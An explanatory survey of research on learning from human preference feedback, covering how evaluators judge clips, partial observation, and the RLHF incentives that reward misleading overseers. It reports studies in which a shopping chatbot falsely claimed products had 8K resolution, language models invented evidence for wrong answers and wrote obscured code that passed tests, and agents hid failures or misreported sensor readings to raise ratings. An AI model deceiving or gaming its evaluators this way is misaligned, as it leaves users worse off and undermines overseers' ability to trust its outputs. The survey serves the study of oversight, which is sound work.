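An observer who judges behaviour by regret has to know what the best behaviour would have been. Knox and colleagues accept that people will be worse at this in tasks they don't know well. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) adopts a model in which the observer adds the reward in the clip to a rough forecast of the reward the agent she is watching will go on to receive, so she doesn't need a view on how a perfect agent would behave.

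### Which account fits people's choices

Knox and colleagues taught people a computer game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. They then showed people pairs of short routes and asked which they preferred. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

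The regret model had a loss of 0.57 on choices held back from the fitting, and the partial return model had a loss of 0.62. This means the models gave the option a person chose a typical probability of about 0.57 and 0.54, respectively. The regret model therefore did better, but both models left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the route that had improved the van's prospects more, which is more direct evidence that people look beyond the clip.

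Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether an engineer can get people to judge clips the way his program assumes. They compared each treated group with an untreated one. "Yes" in the table means a statistically significant shift towards the intended preference model.

| Treatment | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
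|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's score | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to compute the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach them in one game, test them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the wording of the question | 9 | Yes | No |

In the third experiment, untreated people already followed regret more closely than people trained to use partial return followed partial return, so training in regret had less room to have an effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suspect that computing regret and then learning a second game tired people out.

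Asking people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved them towards partial return. The engineer could easily try a similar question, but with nine people per group and a small effect, he shouldn't count on it to remove the forecast from her answers.

These experiments support the view that people judge more than the reward within a clip, but they don't separate regret from bootstrapped return. The games in the table involved no chance, and the participants had learned the rules. In such games, regret and bootstrapped return predict the same choices if both clips start from the same position and people forecast accurately. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran one further experiment, with random tunnels and ten people per group. They tried to move people towards regret and towards a variant of bootstrapped return that assumes accurate forecasts, but neither intended shift was significant.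 They left bootstrapped return itself, which allows for mistaken forecasts, for later work.

### Mistaking a means for an end

Suppose the observer judges the two parcel clips by bootstrapped return, but the engineer's program is written for partial return. The observer chooses B 88 times in 100, so the program calculates that B earned 2 more than A. If other comparisons have already fixed the reward for a delivery at 1, only the reward for charging, *c*, can account for the difference. B's total of 2 + *c* must exceed A's total of 3 by 2, so *c* is 3.

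She values charging only because it allows more deliveries. The 3 is the difference between the four deliveries she expected after clip B and the one she expected after clip A. Charging takes about as long as one delivery, so if topping up a full battery also counts as charging, the robot earns most by staying at the charger all day and delivering nothing.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study how little of this confusion it takes to do serious harm. They say that a learned reward function *r̂* conflates reward and value if, apart from its zero and unit, it is a mixture of the two:

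*r̂* = (1 − β) × *r* + β × *V*

Here *r* is the person's true reward function, *V* gives the value of each state under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation.

Their example has three states. The agent starts in an ordinary state that pays 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε and reaches a preparatory state that costs 1. From there it can move on to the goal, which pays *M* and sends it back to the ordinary state, or it can stay where it is. An agent that always moves on earns this much per step:

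ε(*M* − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

With *M* = 20 and ε = 1/15, that is about 1.12. If the learned reward function is correct except that it assigns the preparatory state more than 1.25, a sixteenth of the goal's reward, the agent maximises its learned reward by entering the preparatory state and never leaving. The person then gets −1 per step, the worst possible average in this example.

For these numbers, any β above about 0.13 has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the agent ends up with −1 if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. When a goal has a high reward but can rarely be reached, the preparatory state is very valuable, so even a small share of that value can outweigh the state's drawback.

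The usual fitting method, which assumes partial return, can learn *V* itself, up to a constant, rather than a small share of it. This happens when each clip is a single step, both clips in a pair start from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states. In the example with ε = 1/15, learning *V* gives the worst result whenever the reward at the goal is more than about 1.08.

Marklund and colleagues see the same problem in an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder to get a key. Its learned reward function gave reward for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there. They admit that real reward functions probably don't fit their exact definition of conflation, so the theorem shows how the failure can happen but not how common it is.

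An observer who judges behaviour by regret creates a smaller problem. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a program that wrongly assumes she judges by partial return. The program learns to score each action by how far it falls short of the best action in that state. An agent that maximises this score still behaves optimally, because the best action in each state scores zero and every worse action scores less. This holds only if the scores are exact, and Marklund and colleagues note that agents did poorly in several tasks when the scores were approximate.

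### Separating her goals from her forecasts

Marklund and Van Roy solve this by fitting two functions to her choices, a reward *r* for each step and a value *V* for the state in which a clip ends. The robot keeps *r* and can discard *V*, because it can make its own forecasts.

If two clips end in the same state, *V* adds the same amount to both, so any preference she has between them must come from *r*. For example, the engineer could show her one clip in which the robot charges twice and another in which it charges once and waits, both ending with a full battery in the same place. If she has no preference, charging has no reward of its own. Once he knows *r*, he can learn *V* from her comparisons of clips with different endings.

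Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works even if her forecasts are wrong. They make two assumptions:

1. Some reward function represents her preferences between complete futures, including uncertain ones. These futures never end, and she prefers those with the higher expected total reward.
2. She has a fixed picture of how the agent will behave and how the world will respond. She prefers one clip to another exactly when, in that picture, she prefers the future that begins with it.

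Her picture can be inaccurate, but the effects of a clip must be temporary in it, so that the starting state does not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. Under these assumptions, some pair of functions *r* and *V* reproduces all her preferences between clips. In any such pair, *r* alone represents her preferences between complete futures.

They also tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-cell grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices between clips of the robot's movement, but the program recovered the same reward function from both. When the clips in each pair were three cells long and ended in different places, the program needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster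 when the paired clips ended in the same place, especially when expected future rewards were large.

The method does no harm if she judges by partial return, because the program can set *V* to zero everywhere. Regret is a more serious possibility, because if she judges by it and has false beliefs about how the world works, none of the three models reliably recovers her goals. The experiments on people can't rule this out, since participants were taught how the game worked.

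### When the clip changes the forecast

The theorem fails for the parcel robot because the theorem's reward function depends on states the observer sees, and she can't see inside the box. When evaluators do see everything, the first assumption to fail is probably that their beliefs about the future stay fixed, because people learn about an agent by watching it.

Suppose an observer compares two clips. Each shows two deliveries and ends in the same place with the same battery level, but in one the robot swerves to avoid a lamppost. She doesn't mind the swerve itself, but it makes her think the robot drives badly, so she expects two more deliveries from it instead of four and prefers the other clip. The model allows only one value for the final state, so the only way to fit her preference is to give the swerve a reward of −2. The robot would then give up a delivery to avoid a harmless swerve.

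The engineer could treat everything the observer has seen as part of the state, but then each history would need its own value, and he would need far more choices. Marklund and Van Roy suggest a related extension, in which the observer is uncertain how the world works and updates her beliefs as she watches a clip. The other assumptions seem less likely to fail. For example, the requirement that effects be temporary would cause trouble only if she expected permanent ones, such as a robot never running again after falling into a canal, and most clips show nothing like that.

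An agent can also learn to change the observer's forecast. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a larger language model playing the customers. When customers rated the advice before finding out how their purchases turned out, their satisfaction rose during training while the actual benefit to them fell below zero. One chatbot had learned to raise the customer's expectations, which was easier than finding a better product. It claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did.

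Liang and colleagues' remedy is to simulate what happens after the purchase and show the result to the evaluator before she gives her rating. The simulation doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. With this change, both satisfaction and actual benefit rose. The main results come from simulated customers, so they are better evidence of how the incentive affects a chatbot than of how easily the chatbot would mislead people. However, Liang and colleagues also report improvements in a study with human participants.

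The engineer in the parcel example could get a similar effect by letting both recordings run to the end of the day. She would no longer have to predict anything, and if her forecasts were right, she would see four deliveries in one recording and six in the other. The three accounts then agree, provided both days start from the same position and chance plays no part. However, comparing two whole days takes her much longer than comparing two short clips, and still gives the program only one answer.

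## When the observer sees only part of what happened

A recording of a delivery normally shows the street, the front door and the box, but not the vase. The observer infers the rest from her beliefs.

Lang and colleagues model this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training an agent on people's comparisons or ratings. Let *h* be a trajectory, which is everything that happened, and let *G*(*h*) be its return, the total value it has for her. She sees only an observation *y*. Her belief B(*h* | *y*) gives the probability of each trajectory given what she saw, and she judges the observation by the return she expects:

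Judgement of *y* = Σₕ B(*h* | *y*) × *G*(*h*)

When she compares two recordings, these judgements take the place of the scores in the logistic model.

In the parcel example, suppose that breakages never show on the outside of the box. The observer believes the vase is intact with probability 0.95 if the box arrives on time and 0.98 if it arrives late. She therefore rates every on-time delivery at 0.95 and every late one at 0.784, whether or not the vase is broken.

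### What training then maximises

The ordinary fitting program treats each choice as a verdict on the whole trajectory. The rate at which she prefers one recording to another reveals the difference between her two judgements, so with enough comparisons the program can recover all her judgements, apart from a constant. If each trajectory *h* always produces the same observation *y*(*h*), the program ends up giving *h* this score, with *k* running over all the trajectories she might imagine:

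*A*(*h*) = Σₖ B(*k* | *y*(*h*)) × *G*(*k*)

*A* is the apparent return, the value the trajectory seems to have given what the observer saw. An agent trained on the reward function fitted to her judgements learns the policy with the highest average apparent return, which may not have the highest average actual return. The same happens in direct preference optimisation, which trains an agent on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function.

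The two averages would agree if she knew exactly which policy had produced each recording and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, because her errors on individual deliveries would then cancel out. She would judge a punctual box at 0.74 if it came from a robot that delivers everything fast, and at 0.98 if it came from one that replaces knocked parcels. But the boxes look identical, so she would need to know the robot's policy before she judged it, which Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic.

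### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An observer overestimates a trajectory when its apparent return is above its return, and underestimates it when the apparent return is below. Lang and colleagues average each kind of error over the trajectories a policy produces. The robot with the shock sensor, which gets a high reading on half of its parcels, has these averages under two policies:

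| Policy | Return | Apparent return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace after a high reading | 0.882 | 0.867 | 0.017 | 0.032 |
| Deliver everything fast | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.247 | 0.037 |

Training on her comparisons selects the second policy, because a late box always looks worse to her than one that arrives on time. This is deceptive inflation, which a policy shows relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation and average apparent return are both higher. The reference here is the policy that is truly best.

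Lang and colleagues use "deceptive" to mean systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The robot in this example can do that by delivering broken vases on time, even though it never lies or rewraps a box and needn't represent her beliefs at all.

Overjustification is the opposite failure, in which the agent gives up too much return to look as good as it is. A policy shows overjustification if both its average underestimation and its average return are lower than the reference policy's. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, which informs the supervisor but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

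A more suspicious observer could cause this in the parcel robot. If every reading is low, fast delivery is worth 0.98, but suppose she puts the chance of an intact vase in a closed box at only 0.85. The robot can stop to photograph the vase, which makes the parcel slightly late and lowers the value of an intact one to 0.9. With a photograph, she correctly judges the average delivery to be worth 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882. That is more than the 0.85 she gives a closed box, so the robot learns to photograph every vase, even though this lowers the true average value of a delivery from 0.98 to 0.882. If she held the usual belief of 0.95, the robot would take no photographs.

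Lang and colleagues prove that whenever partial observation leads training to a worse policy, that policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. For every trajectory, apparent return minus return equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the same holds for a policy's averages. Suppose one policy is best by apparent return but not by return, and another is best by return but not by apparent return. The first has a higher average apparent return and a lower average return than the second, so the difference between its apparent return and its return is larger. Its average overestimation must therefore be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its average underestimation must be lower, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

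### What her feedback leaves open

The ordinary program goes wrong because it treats her judgement of a box as a judgement of the vase. A better program would use information about what she sees and believes to look for returns that explain her choices. Even with unlimited comparisons, it might not find the right returns.

Her judgement of a punctual box is 0.95 times the value of an intact vase plus 0.05 times the value of a broken one. Add 1 to the value of the intact vase and take 19 from the value of the broken one, and the judgement is still:

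0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0.95

She values a broken parcel the same whether it is late or not, so the 19 also lowers her judgement of late boxes. Adding about 0.39 to the value of an intact, late parcel brings that judgement back to 0.784.

Linear algebra describes all such changes at once. Arrange her beliefs in a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each thing that may have happened:

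| What she sees | Intact, on time | Intact, late | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual box | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Late box | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Multiplying B by a list of values gives the list of her judgements. A change to the values leaves her judgements alone if B times the change is zero, and the set of all such changes is called the kernel of B. Here it consists of the multiples of (1, 0.39, −19), including negative ones. The robot can therefore end up with very different objectives that fit her feedback equally well:

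| Values of on time, late and broken | After a high reading | After a low reading | What she really gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0 (hers) | Replace | Deliver | 0.882 |
| 2, 1.19, −19 | Replace | Deliver | 0.882 |
| 0, 0.41, 19 | Deliver | Replace | 0.642 |

The last row describes a customer who wants broken vases. She would make the same choices between closed boxes as the observer, and a robot that served her would deliver the knocked parcels and replace the sound ones. Its result, 0.642, is worse than the ordinary program's 0.74. Lang and colleagues also give an example in which a return function that fits all the feedback leads to a worse policy than maximising apparent return.

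A return is normally a sum of rewards, one for each state the agent passes through, so not every list of values is a possible return function. Lang and colleagues write Γ for the matrix that turns rewards into returns. The image of Γ is the set of returns it can produce, and the ambiguity is the overlap between this image and the kernel of B. They prove that a return function fits all her choice probabilities exactly when it differs from the true one by a member of the ambiguity plus a constant. Her feedback therefore identifies the return, apart from the constant, if and only if the ambiguity contains only zero.

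Suppose the engineer sometimes opens a box in front of her when it arrives on time, and her return is one reward for the state of the vase plus another for how the robot hands it over. The change that adds 1 to the return for an intact vase in a closed box and subtracts 19 for a broken one would widen the difference between the two by 20. Because the rewards add up, the difference would have to widen by 20 for open boxes too. She judges open boxes by what she sees, so the change would no longer fit her judgments, which removes the ambiguity.

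### A test with known beliefs

Lang and colleagues tried this on two software tasks with a simulated person, whose exact choice probabilities they gave to the program. In the first task, an agent installs two pieces of graphics software. It can skip the second piece, install it with normal logging, or install it in a way that hides error messages. In the second task, the agent installs Python and its NumPy library. It can skip NumPy, install it with normal logging, which prints nothing if the installation succeeds, or install it with a long log that the person would rather not see. If the log is empty, the person has to guess whether the agent skipped NumPy or installed it successfully.

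| Task | Her belief when the log is silent | Ordinary program | Program that knows her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics software | 0.5 that the agent hid a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| Graphics software | 0.9 that the agent hid a failure | Installs normally | Skips it (optimal) |
| NumPy | 0.9 that the installation worked | Skips it | Installs normally (optimal) |
| NumPy | 0.1 that the installation worked | Installs with the long log | Installs normally (optimal) |

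The program that knew her beliefs found the optimal policy in three of the four cases, and the ordinary program found it in none. Some ambiguity remains in the graphics task, which explains the failure in the first row. The theory predicts the same ambiguity in the second row, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The theory guarantees success only in the two NumPy cases, where the ambiguity vanishes.

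Real beliefs are never known exactly, but Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity vanishes, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. How small it has to be depends on the case. For example, if the observer has seen open boxes with intact vases but never a broken one, the program has to infer the penalty for breakage from her judgement of closed boxes. If her penalty for a breakage is 1 and she puts the chance of breakage in a closed box at 0.05, she marks the box down by 0.05. A program that thought she put the chance at 0.01 would infer a penalty of 5. The rarer she thinks an event is, the more the program has to scale up her judgement of it, so an error of four percentage points in her assumed belief leads to a fivefold error in the inferred penalty.

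### Beliefs about features

It is hard to believe that anyone carries around probabilities for every possible trajectory. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in features, such as "broken" or "late", and that the return is the sum of the features present, each multiplied by how much she likes it. A human belief model, in their sense, has four parts:

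- a set of features;
- an ontology, which gives the true strength of each feature in each trajectory;
- a feature belief function, which gives the strength she thinks each feature has, given an observation;
- the set of rewards for features that the engineer considers possible.

The model is complete if every change in the rewards that leaves the observer's feedback unchanged also leaves the returns unchanged. This holds whenever the true features of each possible trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of the features she has believed to be present across her observations.

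In one example, a person rates pieces of code. She cares about security holes, syntax errors, simplicity, and whether the code is valid. Only one piece she sees has a security hole, and she misses it. As far as she knows, she has never rated code with a security hole, so a reward function that rewards the agent for leaving holes in its code fits her feedback as well as the true one does.

She might also rate a piece of code with a hole that she does notice. It has the same features as the piece she misread, but she rates it differently, say −2 instead of 1. A program designed on the assumption that she saw everything could not account for the difference. A program with access to her beliefs would compute that a security hole is worth −3 to her, and could apply this to every hole, including those she would overlook. She doesn't have to judge every piece of code correctly, as long as she sometimes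 recognises each feature and the program has information about when she does.

Prior knowledge can also complete a model. For example, three ratings of children's stories are too few to determine how much a child likes each of four story features, but they are enough if the engineer already knows that the child's liking for scary stories is the exact opposite of the child's liking for moral lessons. Similarly, an engineer who ruled out any reward for breakage would exclude the possibility that the customer wants broken vases.

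The engineer can't write down the observer's true feature set, let alone her beliefs, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. One belief model covers another if, for any rewards the second allows, some rewards in the first produce the same returns and the same feedback. If the engineer's model covers hers and is complete, any rewards in it that reproduce her feedback give the true returns. For example, an engineer whose model separates cracked vases from shattered ones can represent a person who only thinks of "broken" by adding his two features together. But his model needs feedback that distinguishes them, unless he already knows they have equal rewards. In general, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the one it covers.

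Lang and Forré propose building such a model from a large trained network and using the network's internal representation of a trajectory as the features. A linear translation from those features to the observer's has to exist, but nobody has to find it. Sparse autoencoders, which map a network's internal activity linearly to concepts people can recognise, provide some evidence that such a translation exists.

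The engineer also needs a second network that represents an observation as the observer would understand it. If she merely lacks information, he can use the first network and give it only her observation. If the network also represents things in the observation that she would not understand, he might prompt it to interpret the observation as a typical evaluator would, or use a version from earlier in its training, hoping that it misses the same things she does. He then uses her ratings to learn one weight for each internal feature of the second network, and applies the same weights to the features the first network computes from the whole trajectory.

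For the parcel robot, the scoring program would learn from her ratings using only the box's appearance, then score the robot using the full record. In ordinary RLHF, it uses the full record for both steps, so it learns to give broken vases in clean boxes a score of 0.95.

Lang and Forré offer a theory and a proposal and leave the experiments to later work. They call imitating the observer's beliefs the most speculative part. A network told to answer like a typical evaluator may change only its answers while its internal features still represent the crack she missed, and the weights would then be wrong.

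### Why an agent that shares her goal may hide things

In all these cases the agent hides something because it maximises the observer's judgement rather than her return. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent that maximises her actual return would ever hide anything.

An assistance game has two players, a human and an assistant, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on the human's preferences, which only she knows, so the assistant has to learn them. In the partially observable version, each player sees only part of the world, and either player's actions can change what the other sees. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair gives a higher expected reward.

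An action by the assistant interferes with the observer's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give her strictly more information. One signal gives strictly more information than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first, but not the reverse.

An optimal assistant often reveals bad news. In one example, an installation succeeds half of the time, and the human must decide whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, she expects −0.5 from the experiment, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation and averages 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never has to interfere with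 the human's observations, provided that she also plays optimally.

An assistant with private information may have to interfere with what the observer sees. In an example adapted from Emmons and colleagues, the observer picks one of ten vases from a screen, and the robot's sensor has flagged four of them as knocked. If the robot can communicate only by removing vases from the screen, it should remove those four. Each removal deprives her of information, but if she knows the robot's rule, she learns more from the short list than from the full one, because it shows which vases are sound. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference when it is measured over the assistant's whole policy rather than action by action. The robot also doesn't need to remove vases if it can freely send her messages.

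The other two incentives come from how she makes decisions. One arises if she always takes the option she likes best at the moment and never uses a choice to send a signal. For example, an assistant may benefit from knowing whether she prefers computers built for graphics or for general work, when only general-purpose machines are available today. It can make one of the two machines on offer look like a graphics machine, watch which she picks, and use the answer in later decisions on her behalf. This false display counts as interference even by the policy-wide measure. It is unnecessary if she and the assistant can talk freely, or if they have agreed on a code in which her choice reveals her preference.

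The last incentive arises if she makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. Suppose she has to choose between two settings of a program, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so she expects that setting to be worth 4, the average of 1 and 7. If her choices follow the logistic model, she averages about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant should hide the manual. Her average is lower with the manual because she makes more mistakes when it shows a difference of only 1.

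Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, without human subjects. The simulated human saw one attribute of each product, and the assistant saw another attribute of some of them. Interference never helped when the assistant had no private observations. The benefit grew with the number of private observations, until interference destroyed too much of the human's information.

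An engineer who catches a robot hiding something therefore can't conclude from this alone that its objective is wrong. But he can check whether each excuse applies. If the robot can message the observer but hides a broken vase anyway, the excuse that it had no other way to tell her doesn't apply.

### Experiments with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a language model for human approval makes real people worse at judging its outputs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right, while a language model argued for one of them. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), so most readers couldn't check everything. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Each group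 judged outputs for 250 questions, from both before and after training, without knowing which were which.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general human preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

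The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three experiments. The evaluators weren't putting in less effort, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the outputs produced after training. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read but passed the tests the evaluators thought of.

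The programming result is the weakest evidence about approval, because the training did not use human judgements directly. Training rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which Wen and colleagues chose as a stand-in for how people check code.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised a more serious doubt about the whole study, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They reviewed its code and experiments in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, and may explain a significant part of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a forum post on the critique, they add that they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback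 creates incentives to mislead people.

The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads evaluators. The shopping chatbots of Liang and colleagues (2025) raised customers' satisfaction while leaving them worse off. This is better evidence that agents can learn to act on the incentive, but language models played most of the customers. Lang and Forré mention other tests with simulated overseers. In one, the overseer couldn't tell whether the agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. The effect has the same direction in the theory and the simulations, but its size among real people remains uncertain.

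### Which remedy to use

The simplest remedy is to show the observer more. If the engineer opens a random share of the boxes before the observer judges them, and the robot can't predict which, fast delivery after a high reading looks worse to her. When he opens a share *q*, the average apparent return of such a delivery is 0.95 − 0.45*q*. He would have to open more than about 37% of the boxes to bring this below the 0.784 return of a replacement and so correct the ordinary program.

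He can do much better by training only on comparisons of opened boxes. She then judges the vases themselves, and any share of opened boxes is enough if it yields enough comparisons. This works only if the program applies what it learns about open boxes to closed ones, so it must score the vase and not the open lid. Lang and colleagues also point to work on combining a few judgements based on full observation, which are hard to obtain, with many based on partial observation, which are easy to obtain.

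Asking the agent takes less work, but it can make things worse. If the observer asks the robot for its shock reading and believes the answer, she will judge a fast delivery at 0.98 after "low" and at 0.5 after "high". A robot trained on her judgements then does best by delivering everything fast and always answering "low". Its apparent return rises from 0.95 to 0.98, while her actual return stays at 0.74. The free messages in the assistance game help because that assistant already has her return as its goal. It would be safer to let her read the sensor directly, with the engineer's figures for what each reading means. She would then judge a fast delivery after a high reading at 0.5, and the robot would learn to fetch a replacement.

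Modelling the observer's beliefs is most useful when nobody can inspect the box or the sensor. For the parcel robot, the engineer has already asked her for the main numbers, 0.05 and 0.02, and he knows without asking that she doesn't want vases broken. For a chatbot that reads hundreds of web pages before it answers, nobody has such a list, and the proposal to extract one from a trained network is untested.

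None of this works for a feature she never detects. If she could not recognise a hairline crack even in an open box, her judgements of deliveries would contain no information about cracks, however many deliveries she judged. The engineer could still ask her whether she would rather have a late parcel for certain or a gamble between a perfect vase and a cracked one. Because the question describes the outcomes, she can answer it without being able to detect a crack.

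## What past behaviour tells the observer about future outcomes

The observer's 0.05 and 0.02 for breakage are forecasts based on deliveries she has watched. The engineer wants to apply them to deliveries the robot hasn't made yet, perhaps on other streets or in other weather. Even if she had seen inside every box and missed nothing, she would still have to infer what the robot will do from what it has done. People usually do this by ascribing a goal. If she thinks the robot's goal is to arrive on time, she would presumably expect it to take a short cut when one opens.

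### Any behaviour maximises something

Suppose the robot has made 100 trips, 70 of them fast and 30 careful. We can define a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the robot did on each trip and 0 to anything else. The robot maximised this function perfectly, but we could construct such a function for any other record too. Two functions can both fit all 100 trips even if one gives 1 to going fast on trip 101 and the other gives 1 to going carefully. The observer therefore can't predict what the robot will do just from the assumption that it maximises some utility function.

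Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, put the argument in one line. Let *x* be what the agent perceived, θ the hidden state of the world and *a*(*x*) the action it took. Then this utility function explains everything it did:

*u*(*a*, θ, *x*) = 1 if *a* = *a*(*x*), and 0 otherwise

An agent with this utility function needs no beliefs about θ. They remedy this by not letting utility depend on *x*. The parcel robot can then value delivering an intact vase quickly, but it cannot value going fast after a low reading for its own sake. A shock reading can affect its choice only by changing what it believes about the vase.

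With this restriction, an engineer can test an agent's stated beliefs without knowing its utility function. If the agent acts on the probabilities it reports, then among cases with the same report, its action can't carry further information about the outcome. Suppose the robot reports a 0.26 chance of breakage for every parcel but leaves half of them at the depot. The engineer then finds that half of the parcels left behind are broken, compared with 2 per cent of those delivered. The robot's choices contain information missing from its reports, so no permitted utility function can make the two consistent. The agent's choices must also shift towards actions that are worth relatively more in a state as the reported probability of that state rises.

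Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to language models on four medical diagnosis tasks, giving sixteen combinations of model and task. In all sixteen, the model's decisions contained information about the patient that its stated probability lacked. The discrepancy was fairly small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the diagnosis by 5 or 6 per cent on average for DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Passing both tests would show only that some nearly rational agent with the model's stated beliefs could have made the same choices in the cases tested. A sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

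### Weighing goals against reflexes

Another way to deal with trivial goals is to give them little weight from the start. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) imagine an observer who watches something move and asks whether it is better described as an agent, which pursues a goal, or as a device, which simply reacts to its inputs. The distinction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who considered a thermostat the simplest artifact that people can usefully describe in terms of goals. The thermostat's goal, "keep the room near 20 degrees", is about as short as its rule, "switch on when it's below 20".

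In their experiments, an object moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The observer starts with a probability of one half for each description. If the object is an agent, its goal is one of the four balloons, each equally likely at first, and it takes a best step towards that balloon except for some unknown share of mistakes. If it is a device, its move depends only on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. Each description gives a probability to the moves the observer saw, and Bayes' rule turns these into a verdict:

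P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

The observer can't conclude that the agent's goal was to make exactly the moves it made, because that isn't one of the four candidate goals. Orseau and colleagues also discuss a version that allows every goal a computer program could express, in which a goal's starting weight halves for each extra bit needed to describe it. Spelling out 25 moves in four directions would take about 50 bits, so that goal would start with a weight of roughly one in 10¹⁵. It would fit the record perfectly, but a much shorter goal that fitted nearly as well would end up with more weight.

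| What the object did | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device, almost certainly |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device, almost certainly |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The slow trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a simple set of reflexes would seldom get there.

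In another trial, the object headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. The observer strongly favoured the agent description if her starting beliefs allowed goals to change along the way, and the device description if they didn't. The moves were the same in both cases, so the difference came from her starting beliefs.

The observer's starting beliefs matter most when the two descriptions of the agent fit its past behaviour equally well. A delivery robot that has always taken the main road may be following a painted line, or it may be heading for her door by the quickest route. Both kinds of robot act alike while the road is open, so she couldn't learn from a year of ordinary deliveries which kind it is. If the road closes, the first will stop and the second will turn into a side street.

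### Predicting choices after a change

Suppose the observer knows everything that has been in doubt so far: that the robot is an agent, what its goal is, and that it maximises expected utility. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much she could then predict about its choices in a new environment.

The agent is assumed to have a world model that is a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value from its causes, some of them hidden. The agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model. The agent is also "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts what follows each decision in the familiar environment. The observer has data on what followed every decision there, including the utility, but she can't see the equations. The environment then changes in a way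 the agent knows about, and the observer has to say which decisions the agent might make. The agent is weakly predictable if she can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one.

Their running example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A patient's blood pressure also affects the result, and here it has two levels, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient:

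| Type | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Fails | Works |
| 2 | B | Fails | Works |
| 3 | B | Works | Fails |
| 4 | A | Works | Works |
| 5 | B | Fails | Fails |

The observer can't see the types, only how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients overall and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so the AI prescribes treatment 1.

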